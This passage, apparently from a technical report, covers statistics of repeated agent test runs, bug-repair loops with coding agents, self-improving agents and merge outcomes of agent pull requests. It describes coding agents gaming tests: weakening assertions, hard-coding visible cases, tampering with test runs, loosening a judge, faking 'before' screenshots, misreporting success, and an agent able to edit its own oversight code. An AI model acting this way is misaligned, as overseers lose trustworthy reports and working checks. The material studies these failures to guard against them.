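Repeating the runs makes this less likely. If the old version must fail three times and the new one must then pass three times, the chance is 0.3³ × 0.7³, or about 0.9%. The chance for n runs of each version is

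((1 − p)p)ⁿ

where p is how often the unchanged agent passes. A single pair is least reliable when p is 50%, which gives 25%.

The difference grows when a coding agent keeps trying. If it makes ten useless edits and checks each with one new run of each version, the chance that at least one edit appears to work is about 91%, compared with about 9% for three runs of each version. A reviewer should therefore ask how many attempts came before the one in the pull request.

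This assumes that the runs are independent and that only the code changes between them. An outage could make all three old runs fail and end before the new ones start. A model update or data left over from an earlier run could have the same effect. In OpenClaw's June 2026 description of Mantis, the old version runs first and the new one follows on the same machine, so such changes could occur between them. Alternating old and new runs would reduce the risk.

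The stricter check also rejects real fixes. If an edit raises the pass rate from 70% to 95%, one run of each version confirms the fix 28.5% of the time, while three runs of each confirm it only 2.3% of the time. Even a perfect fix would pass the stricter check only 2.7% of the time, because the old version rarely fails three times in a row.

| Old version passes | New version passes | One of each confirms the fix | Three of each confirm it |
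|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% (useless edit) | 21% | 0.9% |
| 70% | 95% | 28.5% | 2.3% |
| 70% | 100% | 30% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 95% | 85.5% | 62.5% |
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

Requiring three failures followed by three passes therefore suits faults that occur nearly every time. For an occasional fault, it makes more sense to estimate the old version's pass rate from many runs and test the new version against that rate. If the old version passes 70% of the time, an unchanged agent has about a 4% chance of passing nine times in a row. An agent with a perfect fix would always pass all nine runs, and one with a fix that works 95% of the time would do so 63% of the time.

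At SpecOps's average of 73 cents per run, three runs of each version cost about $4.40, and a hundred runs to measure the old version cost $73. Once a team understands the fault, it can save some of this money by turning the scenario into a smaller test. OpenClaw's June documentation recommended doing this for most bugs that Mantis reproduces.

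## From a failed test to a proposed change, including changes to the agent's own code

A failed run shows that something went wrong, but rarely where. Before a coding agent proposes a fix, it should check whether somebody has already reported the fault, reproduce it and trace its cause. Agents can now do all of this and write the fix. The result is hardest to trust when the same agent also decides whether the fix worked.

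### Removing duplicates

Automated testers repeatedly report the same fault. For example, more than half of IntellAgent's confirmed violations on one model were of the same rule. A pipeline that opened a pull request for each report would produce many competing fixes for what may be one problem.

Anthropic's *Find likely duplicate GitHub issues through parallel search and evidence filtering* is a prompt that has Claude Code check whether a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) duplicates another in the same project. In the copy on Glama, a directory of AI tools, one agent first checks that the issue is still open and that it describes a specific problem, and another summarises it. Five agents then search in parallel with different keywords, since two people rarely describe a fault in the same words. Claude Code drops weak matches and posts up to three candidates.

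Searching by wording can miss related failures in agent software, because one cause can produce quite different complaints. For example, one customer might get a refund after the deadline by giving the wrong delivery date, and another by pleading hardship. Both may have succeeded because the refund tool never checks the date. Grouping failures by the rule they broke, or by the first wrong tool call, would probably put these two in the same group.

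### Reproducing the fault first

debbie.codes' *An Agent That Hunts Bugs in My App While I Sleep* describes Debbie O'Brien's loop of two agents, which tests a desktop app where people work alongside AI assistants. Every hour, the first agent opens the real, signed-in app, clicks through it and looks for anything odd. It must label each finding as a bug, a design that works but is awkward, a problem with the test data or setup, a gap in the tests, or inconclusive. It also states how confident it is. It files an issue only for a product bug that it reproduced in that run with clear steps.

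The second agent has to reproduce the bug itself before it may change the code, and it opens no pull request if it can't. Once it has reproduced the bug, it writes a fix and attaches screenshots from before and after, and a person reviews the result. The "before" screenshot needs checking, because O'Brien found that an agent will produce a convincing one from a branch that already contains the fix.

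Most of the bugs were silent failures, such as a chat channel stuck on "Fetching message history" and a token field that appeared to save but hadn't. The first agent also noticed that the workflow editor let people leave without saving, so the team added a warning. Weeks later, the same agent reported that the warning appeared after every successful save. The second agent found that this happened because saving took users to another page before the screen had updated.

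O'Brien says the agents can't see file pickers, login windows or anything else that belongs to the operating system. When something failed silently, they tended to describe a success that hadn't happened, and most of the engineering went into making failures visible. She gives no count of reports, false alarms or merged fixes, so it's hard to say how well the loop works overall.

When the software under test is itself an agent, one failed attempt to reproduce a fault is weak evidence that the fault doesn't exist, since an occasional fault can easily be absent from several runs in a row. Reproducing a behaviour proves that it occurs, but not that it is wrong. A second agent could reproduce a refusal to give a refund on day 31 and then "fix" a refund policy that was working.

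### From the cause to the pull request

Suppose the support agent wrongly refunds Dana on day 31. The event log shows that the agent looked up the order, received the delivery date of 31 August and still made the refund call, after Dana had mentioned 3 September. A coding agent could blame the prompt, which may not specify whose date counts, or the refund tool, which accepts any order.

Adding a sentence to the prompt would make the mistake less likely, but a date check inside the tool would stop the payment every time, regardless of the model's output. The check is therefore the better fix for a rule about money, though it may not be enough. If the agent still tells Dana that her money is on its way after the tool blocks the payment, the prompt needs a change too.

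The fix should come with a regression test, which stays in the repository and fails if the fault returns. Here, that could be a unit test that calls the tool directly for days 30 and 31. Such a test runs without a model and gives the same result each time. The original scenario is also worth keeping, because only a live conversation shows what Dana hears.

A test written alongside a fix easily becomes too narrow. In a July 2026 discussion of coding benchmarks, OpenAI noted that tests in pull requests can be overly strict because they are written to validate one particular change. If Dana's test required the exact words "error: refund window closed", it would reject a correct fix with a different message.

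The text of a pull request should let a reviewer check the work without repeating it. It should include the original report, the cause, the results on the old and new code, the number of failed attempts and anything the agent could not check. Agents don't always supply this. In Bun (2026), a coding bot's commit adds a tool that matches new pull requests to open issues. The commit message lists three checks under "Test plan", but all three boxes are empty, so a reader can't tell whether anyone ran them.

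### Bun's issue bot

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and Anthropic bought its maker in December 2025. In the announcement, Bun's team reported that a Claude Code bot had more merged pull requests than any other account over the previous several months. The team mostly used the bot to fix bugs. Each of its pull requests contained tests that failed on the installed version of Bun and passed on the repaired one.

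At first, people had to summon the bot in a chat, but by 2026 it started by itself. The bot now tries to reproduce every new issue before a person has looked at it, according to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of a live session with Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, and the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny. It can't submit a pull request unless its test fails on the old version and passes on the new one.

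Bun has to be compiled, so an agent can easily edit the source and then test an old build. To prevent this, the project's instruction file gives the bot one command that both builds and runs the program. When a developer catches the same mistake twice, the correction goes into that file.

The bot doesn't work on feature requests unless someone asks it to. A bug report describes something that should already work, but when a user requests a feature such as an image library, someone has to decide whether Bun should have it. Sumner said he wasn't sure that Claude's taste matched his.

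The fail-then-pass rule is a strong filter, but it can give a wrong result when the failing run uses an installed release, which may be weeks older than the branch with the fix. If another developer repaired the bug in between, the test would fail on the release and pass on the branch even if the bot's edit did nothing. Comparing the branch with the commit it started from would avoid this.

Bun also suits this method unusually well because it is a command-line program, so a bot can reproduce most faults without a browser or a conversation. RedMonk independently examined the project's history in *What Bun Can Tell Us About AI, Open Source and Anthropic* (2026) and found that bots wrote more than half of its commits in some periods as early as August 2025, and sometimes more than 80% after the purchase. At least four of the about seven identifiable employees from before the purchase had left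 or stopped contributing. RedMonk thinks it is too early to know whether the code will stay maintainable.

### OpenAI's "harness engineering" experiment

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that banned handwritten code. Starting from an empty repository in late August 2025, the team built an internal product with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex wrote the application, tests, CI configuration, documentation and tools for managing the repository.

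After five months, the repository held about a million lines of code and about 1,500 merged pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo reports a rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day and estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product.

#### How Codex operates the application

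Human testing time soon became the bottleneck, so the team made the application easier for Codex to inspect. Each change gets its own running copy of the application. Codex controls that copy through Chrome's developer tools to read the page structure, take screenshots and move between pages. It can also search the copy's logs, timings and other measurements, which are deleted when the task ends.

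This makes some vague requests testable. An engineer can ask Codex to make the service start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure the startup time, edit the code and restart the service until it meets that limit. Some runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep.

The team first put all its guidance in one large instruction file. That failed because the file took up space needed for the task and soon went out of date. The team now uses a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. Automatic checks enforce rules about code structure, and their error messages include instructions for Codex on how to fix a violation.

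#### From a reported bug to a merge

By February 2026, a single prompt could start the whole sequence. Codex would:

1. check the current state of the code
2. reproduce the reported bug and record a video of it
3. write a fix
4. operate the application to check the fix, and record a second video
5. open a pull request and answer comments from agents and people
6. find and repair any build failures
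7. ask a person only if the decision needed judgment
8. merge the change

The team deliberately sets few requirements for merging. Pull requests stay open only briefly, and if a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it instead of holding up the work. Lopopolo argues that correcting mistakes takes little effort when agents produce so much code and people have so little time, but says the same approach would be irresponsible in a slower project.

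Rerunning failed tests would be a poor habit for agent software, because the inconsistent results may themselves be the bug. An assistant that breaks a rule in 30% of its runs has a 91% chance of passing at least once in two attempts.

#### What the experiment can't show

Codex copies the patterns it finds, including bad ones. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They wrote down their preferences as fixed principles, and background agents now look for violations and open small pull requests to fix them. A person can review most of these in under a minute.

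Lopopolo warns that the full sequence depends heavily on this repository's structure and tools, and that other teams shouldn't expect the same result without a similar investment. The team also doesn't know whether a codebase written by agents will stay coherent over years. The account includes no defect rate or comparison team, so the tenfold saving is only an estimate by the people who built the system. The million lines of working software are the most useful evidence, because they show that such a loop can run for months.

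### When one agent writes the code, the test and the verdict

A coding agent that has to make a test pass can fix the software or cheat. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists kinds of cheating in software tasks, including three that involve testing. An agent can change the standard of correctness, for example by deleting an assertion or editing the expected output. It can write code that works only for the visible tests. It can also tamper with the system that runs the tests. In one case, an agent working on the browser qutebrowser reasoned about a marker that makes the test program skip end-to-end tests.

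Each has an equivalent in the refund example:

| Shortcut | What the coding agent does | What the report shows |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the test | Changes the expected outcome on day 31 to "refund or refusal" | Pass |
| Fit the scenario | Refuses refunds to order 4471 | Pass |
| Tamper with the test run | Skips the scenario whenever the date service responds slowly | No failures |
| Repair a non-bug | Shortens the refund period because a faulty scenario expects a refusal on day 30 | Pass |

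The last row requires no dishonesty. The agent does what the scenario asks, and the shop starts refusing valid claims.

A ban on touching tests would be too blunt, because a repair agent ought to write new ones. *The Verification Horizon* reports a case in which an agent told not to change tests added a new test file to the Django project and ran it. A more workable rule would let the agent add tests freely but require it to send any change to an existing test to somebody else.

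#### How often agents game tests

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating by giving models coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, so any pass means the model cheated. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. *Truthgate* (2026), which reuses some of these tasks, lists the methods: editing the tests, hard-coding special cases, storing extra information between calls, and changing how the program compares values so that a wrong answer counts as equal to the right one.

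Most real bugs can be fixed without cheating, so these tasks are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in daily work. They do closely resemble an automatic repair loop in which a scenario's expected outcome is wrong, as some of AgenTest's are. The agent should then stop and report that the scenario contradicts the business rule, but a loop that runs until every test passes gives it no way to do that.

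*SpecBench* (2026) studies longer projects that do have an honest solution. It defines the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. The gap grew with task complexity. In the most blatant cases, agents memorised the visible tests in a lookup table instead of building the feature. In others, they built features that worked alone but didn't share data with one another. This second failure could be ordinary incompetence, so the gap is a better measure of false progress than of intent to cheat.

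*Truthgate* also points out that benchmarks such as SWE-bench run their tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, which a cheating agent controls. A pipeline can close this particular loophole with little extra work by copying only the agent's changes to the product into a clean checkout, restoring the tests from the main branch and running them there. It can then run the agent's new regression test separately on both the old and the new code.

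### Would a maintainer merge it?

A project's maintainers may not want a fix even if it is honest and passes good tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

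Maintainers disagree even about good code, so METR also had them review 47 human changes that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR counted that rate as a score of 100%, so an agent scores 50% if the maintainers accept 34% of its changes.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below those of the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise. Some of the rejected changes broke project style or were needlessly long. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests.

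The study may understate how well agents perform in practice, or at least be out of date. The agents got one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a change. The maintainers worked without CI, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. On the other hand, METR told the reviewers to ignore missing tests, which would matter a great deal in an automatic repair loop. METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than test scores, but that result depended on which models it counted.

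The study followed a smaller one, METR's *Research Update* (2025), in which staff checked one model's work on 18 tasks by hand. Human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Their checklist included missing tests and documentation, which a hidden test can't detect.

A newer benchmark, Cognition's FrontierCode, suggests that agents still often fall short of maintainers' standards on harder tasks. More than 20 maintainers wrote its criteria for a merge. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports that the best model met them 13.4% of the time on the hardest part of the benchmark in June 2026. This figure is second-hand. Because the tasks were deliberately difficult, it also doesn't mean that maintainers would reject 87% of routine bug fixes.

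METR's result shows the limits of a before/after check in a repair loop. The check can show that one failure is gone, but not that the change is in the right place, that it follows the project's conventions or that future maintainers will understand it.

### When the agent edits its own code

All these problems get worse if the repository contains the agent doing the repairs, because a bad edit can then damage the next round of testing or repair. How much damage it does depends on what the agent edits.

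| What changes | A bad edit | The next cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Product code | The refund tool rejects claims on day 30 | The scenario for day 30 fails, so the agent can find the mistake |
| Prompt | An instruction to be brief makes the agent skip its confirmation question | Failures appear in tasks that seem unrelated to the edit |
| Scenario or oracle | The judge model accepts a cancellation without a clear "yes" | Faulty runs pass, and similar faults can enter unnoticed |
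| Permission setting | The test agent gains access to real payments | A mistake costs real money, and the agent may be able to change the other three |

Product code is the easiest case as long as the tests stay unchanged. But a coding agent that breaks its own file-editing tool has to use the broken tool to repair it.

The case in the third row can do lasting harm without any visible failure. Suppose an airline agent cancels bookings without the customer's consent in 10% of its test runs. The coding agent decides that the judge is too strict and loosens its instructions. The pass rate rises from 90% to 100%, which looks like an improvement although the airline agent hasn't changed. In the next cycle, the coding agent removes the confirmation step to save time. That edit also looks like an improvement, because every scenario still passes under the loosened instructions.

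The simplest protection is to judge every change with the scenarios and oracle that existed before it. If the agent also proposes a change to the oracle, that change belongs in a separate pull request, with examples of the verdicts it would alter.

#### An early experiment

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) let an agent rewrite its own code for 15 rounds. The agent changed the program around the language model, including its prompts and tools, but not the model itself, which was mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

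In each round, the best version so far reads the results of all earlier versions, thinks of an improvement and writes it into the code. The new version then takes a fixed set of tests. "Best" combines the score with cost and speed:

U = 0.5s + 0.25(1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300))

Here, s is the test score from 0 to 1, c the cost per problem in dollars and t the time in seconds. If the agent runs out of time, U is halved.

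The table gives the percentage scores for some of the versions.

| Version | Editing files | Finding definitions | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 35 | 17 | 65 |
| 4 | 88 | 31 | 38 | 54 |
| 9 | 88 | 40 | 47 | 61 |
| 13 | 86 | 40 | 27 | 61 |
| 14 | 94 | 34 | 53 | 67 |
| 15 | 91 | 40 | 51 | 71 |

The score on 50 SWE-bench questions rose from 17% to 53%, far more than chance would explain. The agent started with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, and it soon wrote itself better tools. Version 9 added a way to find where the code defines a name. The run cost about $7,000.

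Progress was uneven. Version 13 fell to 27%, but this didn't ruin the run, because the next round started from the best version rather than the latest. If the agent began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, its later proposals were often variations on it.

The rise from 17% to 53% somewhat overstates the agent's improvement. Each problem had a five-minute limit, which held down the starting score, and much of the early improvement came from faster editing. Robeyns and colleagues also chose the best version and reported its result using the same 50 problems. The tuned agents in *AgentSWE* improved far less on hidden cases than on visible ones, so some of the gain here may well be specific to those 50 problems. The agent improved little on two sets of mathematics and science questions, where the underlying model was already strong.

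The formula also shows how an oracle can reward the wrong thing. An agent that gave up immediately, at no cost, would score 0.5. One that solved 17% of the problems at the first version's average cost and time would score about 0.43, even before any penalty for running out of time. Giving up might have won if SWE-bench had been the only test, but the first version did much better on the other tests and would have scored about 0.59 overall.

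A second model checked on the agent every 30 seconds and could stop it, but the agent was free to edit the oversight code. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests that each version must pass before it can edit the next, and an interface that lets people watch every step.

#### Agents that help build themselves at work

Companies have mostly kept a person involved. Flaherty (2025) says in *Building Self-Coding Agents* that the agent at Augment Code, a maker of programming tools, wrote over 90% of its own roughly 20,000 lines of code under human supervision. The agent added a Google search tool to itself, then used it to look up the documentation it needed to connect to Linear, a project-tracking service.

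The agent also diagnosed why it was slow. It added print statements to its code, ran copies of itself and found that it was loading and processing a user's files one after another. It then changed the code to handle the files in parallel and wrote a stress test. Flaherty does not report the resulting speed.

This process can miss bugs that no test covers, as happened with the agent's shared cache. The agent had written code that prevented two copies from saving at the same moment, but neither copy read the latest data before saving, so one could erase what the other had stored. No test covered that case, so the agent didn't detect its mistake. On Augment's own bug-fixing benchmark, four rounds of testing and revising raised the score by 20%, while about six months of progress in the underlying models raised it by 4%. Flaherty doesn't say how the team calculated these percentages, but the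 difference suggests that better tests helped more than a better model.

Claude Code runs on Bun, which ships inside it, and Claude did much of the work of rewriting Bun in the programming language Rust. In July 2026, Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. A serious mistake in the rewrite could have broken Claude Code, which Anthropic would use to fix the mistake.

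### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

In April 2026, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces weeks of worse results for some Claude Code users to three changes: one to a setting, one to program code and one to a prompt. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or Claude wrote them, so this isn't a documented case of an agent damaging itself. The update is still a good record of what ordinary checks miss in agent software.

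| Change | Purpose | Effect | Time until reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium, 4 March | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent | 34 days |
| Old reasoning cleared after an hour's inactivity, 26 March | Cheaper to resume a session | Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 15 days |
| Prompt limited the length of replies, 16 April | Less verbose answers | Worse code | 4 days |

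The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to Claude Code after a break. A simple bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The same bug probably caused separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too soon. A search for duplicates by wording would have been unlikely to connect those reports.

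This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so fresh test sessions never triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty pull requests. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 didn't. This supports giving review agents more context, but the test covered only one known bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the newer model raises on correct changes.

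The prompt change told Claude to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop.

A drop that small is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 70% to 67%, a team would need about 3,800 independent runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At SpecOps's 73 cents per run, testing both versions would cost about $5,500. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce the number of runs somewhat, but three runs before the change and three after would still be far too few to detect the drop.

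Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might trade intelligence for other gains also get a longer trial period and a gradual release. More of its staff will use the same build as customers, because the version they had been using to test new features differed slightly from the one that was failing.

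## What happens to pull requests opened by agents

Once a coding agent opens a pull request, the repository's maintainers can merge it, close it or leave it open. Most of the evidence about their decisions comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub.

### The AIDev dataset

Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan introduced the AIDev dataset in 2025. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) reports that one edition holds 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. That edition covers five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A later edition adds Google's Jules and holds 2.7 million pull requests, with data up to 24 October 2025.

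Researchers rarely use the whole collection. They usually keep only repositories with a minimum number of stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. This leaves a small part of the data, and that part differs from study to study.

| Part of AIDev | Pull requests | Used to study |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 stars, to August 2025 | 33,596 | Merge rates by agent and task |
| At least 500 stars, merged or closed | 11,048 | Reasons for rejection |
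| At least 500 stars, merged | 6,774 | Later fixes |
| Over 100 stars, to October 2025 | 71,677 | Performance fixes |

AIDev covers agents from 2025, and today's may well do better. Codex opened 65% of the 33,596 pull requests in the first row, so any overall average mostly reflects Codex.

Nachuma and Zibran (2026) note in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* that AIDev also doesn't separate autonomous pull requests from those a person asked for. The figures below are therefore not merge rates for autonomous pull requests alone.

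The account that opened a pull request is only weak evidence of whether a person or an automated loop started it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) reports that Copilot, Devin and Jules use bot accounts, while Codex, Claude Code and usually Cursor work under the developer's own account. But a person can assign a task to a bot account, and an automated loop can use a developer's account.

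### Merge rates by agent and task

When the researchers collected the data, maintainers had merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests and closed 21.6% without merging. The other 6.9% were still open. The table combines figures from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) and *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026).

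| Agent | Pull requests | Merged, all tasks | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 92% | 81% | 82% | 68% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 74% | 60% | 68% | 46% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 75% | 57% | 57% | 67% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 71% | 54% | 43% | 35% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 61% | 38% | 42% | 27% |

Claude Code's 67% merge rate for performance changes is based on three pull requests. Across all agents, maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance changes. An automatic repair loop mostly produces bug fixes, so its merge rate is likely to be a little lower than the overall 71.5%.

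#### Why studies of the same data disagree

The overall merge rate is 71.5%, but it falls to 51% without Codex's pull requests. Excluding pull requests that were still open raises the overall rate to 77%. Among closed pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars, the rate is 61%. All of these figures are correct, but each covers a different set of pull requests.

The averaging method also affects the rates. Rahman and colleagues report an average of 66% for Claude Code, compared with 59% in the table, because they average its rates for each kind of task, so its eight build changes count as much as its 250 new features.

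*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only attempts to make software faster or less wasteful. Language models and then the researchers checked each candidate, which left 1,262 fixes from six agents. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes they had decided on. Claude Code's rate was 73%, well above its 59% across all tasks, but it is based on only 51 fixes, 37 of which were merged.

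#### What the merge rate measures

Much of the gap in merge rates between agents comes from who decides whether to merge. A developer who has already decided to use a change is more likely to merge it than a stranger is. In Qi and colleagues' data, the developer who ran the agent also merged the result in 81% of Codex's merged fixes, 84% of Claude Code's and 95% of Cursor's. For Copilot, Devin and Jules, someone else had to decide whether to merge.

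The repository's habits matter as well. Where maintainers had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests, they accepted 33% of the new performance fixes. Where they had merged more than 90%, they accepted 84%. They also accepted more from an agent whose work they knew:

| Earlier pull requests by the same agent | Performance fixes accepted |
|---|---|
| None in this repository | 37% |
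| Some, but none merged | 31% |
| 1–4 merged | 51% |
| 5–19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

Pull requests did worst when GitHub recorded no association between the submitting account and the repository. Maintainers merged 3 of 48 such fixes. Nearly all 48 came from Copilot's and Devin's bot accounts. A developer who uses an agent to fix strangers' software will probably see a similarly low merge rate.

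Whether a fix is merged still depends partly on the change itself. Merged fixes tended to replace code, with deletions making up 26% of the changed lines, compared with 15% in rejected fixes. Agents often add a new cache or helper, which gives the maintainers more code to look after. Qi and colleagues also gave a judge model 40 pairs of fixes, each pair from the same agent and repository, and it picked the merged one 33 times. This result probably overstates how well the model can tell which fixes will be merged, because it may have remembered some of these public decisions and some merged versions already included improvements from review.

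Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged pull requests were larger and failed more automated checks than merged ones. In their statistical model, each additional failed check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%. Nachuma and Zibran found that rewriting a branch's history during review was also associated with fewer merges, perhaps because reviewers lost track of what they had already read.

A team that compares coding agents by merge rate may therefore learn more about who uses each agent than about the quality of the code it writes. A fairer comparison would use similar tasks in the same repository and have the same people decide which pull requests to merge.

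### Why maintainers reject them

A rejection often says little about the code. Ehsani and colleagues drew 600 rejected pull requests and could still open 562 of them. They gave each one main reason:

| Main reason | Pull requests | Share of the 562 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without meaningful human attention | 228 | 41% |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 25% |
| Failed build or tests | 99 | 18% |
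| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 6% |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4% |
| Everything else | 35 | 6% |

"Everything else" includes test submissions, changes to the wrong branch, licence problems and agents that ignored a reviewer's instructions.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests to see whether the agent was at fault. The agent had clearly failed in 35.7% of them, as shown by, for example, a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow, such as duplication, inactivity or having been opened only as a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

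Agents caused about 36% of the rejections if none of the unexplained ones were due to an agent's mistake, and 69% if all of them were. Among the rejections with a known reason, agents were at fault in 53%.

A lack of response from reviewers doesn't prove that the code was good. Qi and colleagues tried to rerun rejected performance fixes that had reported a measurement, and succeeded with 23. The claimed improvement held up in six, partly held up in four and failed to hold up in 13. One fix was supposed to make a function two to seven times faster, but the function was slower at every size they tried. Most of the 23 ran on small workloads that a coding agent had built for the purpose, so some might have done better in real use.

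A closed pull request may also have contained a good fix. In crewAI, a framework for building agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that put duplicate tool results into a model's prompt. An automated review appeared two minutes later, but no one approved the request, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

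Devin closes its own pull requests when they are neglected, which makes rejection figures harder to interpret. In Qi and colleagues' sample, 37 of its performance fixes ended with a standard message about seven days of inactivity, and 26 of those had received no human comment. Peralta and colleagues blamed the agent for 24% of Devin's rejections and 48% of Codex's. Devin's lower percentage doesn't show that it writes better code, since many of its requests were closed without enough review for anyone to find a fault.

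The code in a duplicate pull request may be fine, but the agent, or whoever set it to work, could often have looked for an existing pull request first. Anthropic uses a Claude Code prompt to search for duplicate bug reports, and a similar search for pull requests would probably prevent some of these duplicates.

### What happens around the merge

#### One developer and one agent

Many merges involve only the developer who ran the agent. In Qi and colleagues' sample, that developer also merged 306 of the 625 accepted performance fixes, or 49%. They merged 209 of these within an hour, and 97% of those quick merges had no human comment or review.

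Other studies also find little discussion, though they count it differently. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests and saw neither a round of feedback and revision nor a reviewer's own commits in 79.1% of them. The agent revised its work after feedback in 7.7%, a reviewer edited the code directly in another 7.7%, and the rest were unclear. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 90.6% of the pull requests they studied, and none on 98.2% of those opened by Codex.

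A reviewer can approve a change without commenting, so a missing comment doesn't prove that nobody reviewed it. A study by Duma and colleagues that also counted approvals without comments found no human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. A developer may also have read and tested the code before the pull request existed, perhaps in the agent's window, where GitHub records nothing. These figures measure how little written review takes place, but not how many people merged code without reading it.

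#### Approval by somebody else

Qi and colleagues compared agents with people in five repositories that received many pull requests from both. The comparison covers the first half of 2025, and the agent was almost always Devin.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,059 | 953 |
| Review or comment from another account | 89% | 95% |
| Approval from another account | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
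| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by somebody other than the author | 39% | 35% |

People's pull requests were merged twice as often as agents', but much of that gap came from people merging their own work without approval, which Devin couldn't do. Among changes that another account had approved, agents' and people's were merged at almost the same rate.

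The high rate of reviews and comments on agents' pull requests is also misleading, because agents write some of them. In crewAI, 220 of the 283 agent pull requests had a comment from a maintainer's account that began by stating that a crew of AI agents had written the review. On 162 of those 220, it was the only comment from an account other than the one that opened the pull request. Agents can also submit approvals, so an approval doesn't always mean that a person looked at the pull request.

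#### Evidence that the change works

Dautovi and Wu tried to measure whether a pull request contains the right checks for what it changes. Their tool, VeeReview, looks for four pairings of a change with a check, such as a changed function with a unit test or a changed interface with an integration test. It uses a fixed rule to match functions with unit tests and a judge model for the other three pairings.

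The researchers compared missing checks in 1,454 pairs of pull requests, each with one by an agent and one by a human, from the same repository and of similar date and size. The agents' pull requests had fewer missing checks on all four measures, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points, although the researchers had expected more. One of the four differences was not statistically significant.

However, the tool failed its accuracy test. Dautovi and Wu had required it to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time on every measure, but agreement ranged from 4% to 60%. The two people who labelled the 25 test cases also barely agreed with each other, so their labels were a poor standard.

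How pull requests are presented may explain part of the result. Agents' pull requests differed from people's in how often they linked to a bug report and changed test files. Adjusting for these differences and for size reduced the gaps by 34% to 60%. On the match decided by the fixed rule, which a well-written description can't sway, the adjusted difference could have been zero. The result isn't good evidence that agents verify their work better than people do.

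An earlier study cited by Qi and colleagues found that agents mentioned some validation in 45.7% of their performance changes, compared with 63.6% for people. In Qi and colleagues' sample, only 11% of the fixes included a performance test or benchmark. Maintainers accepted 55% of fixes that changed a test and 58% of those that didn't, so changing a test didn't seem to make acceptance more likely.

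#### Fixes after the merge

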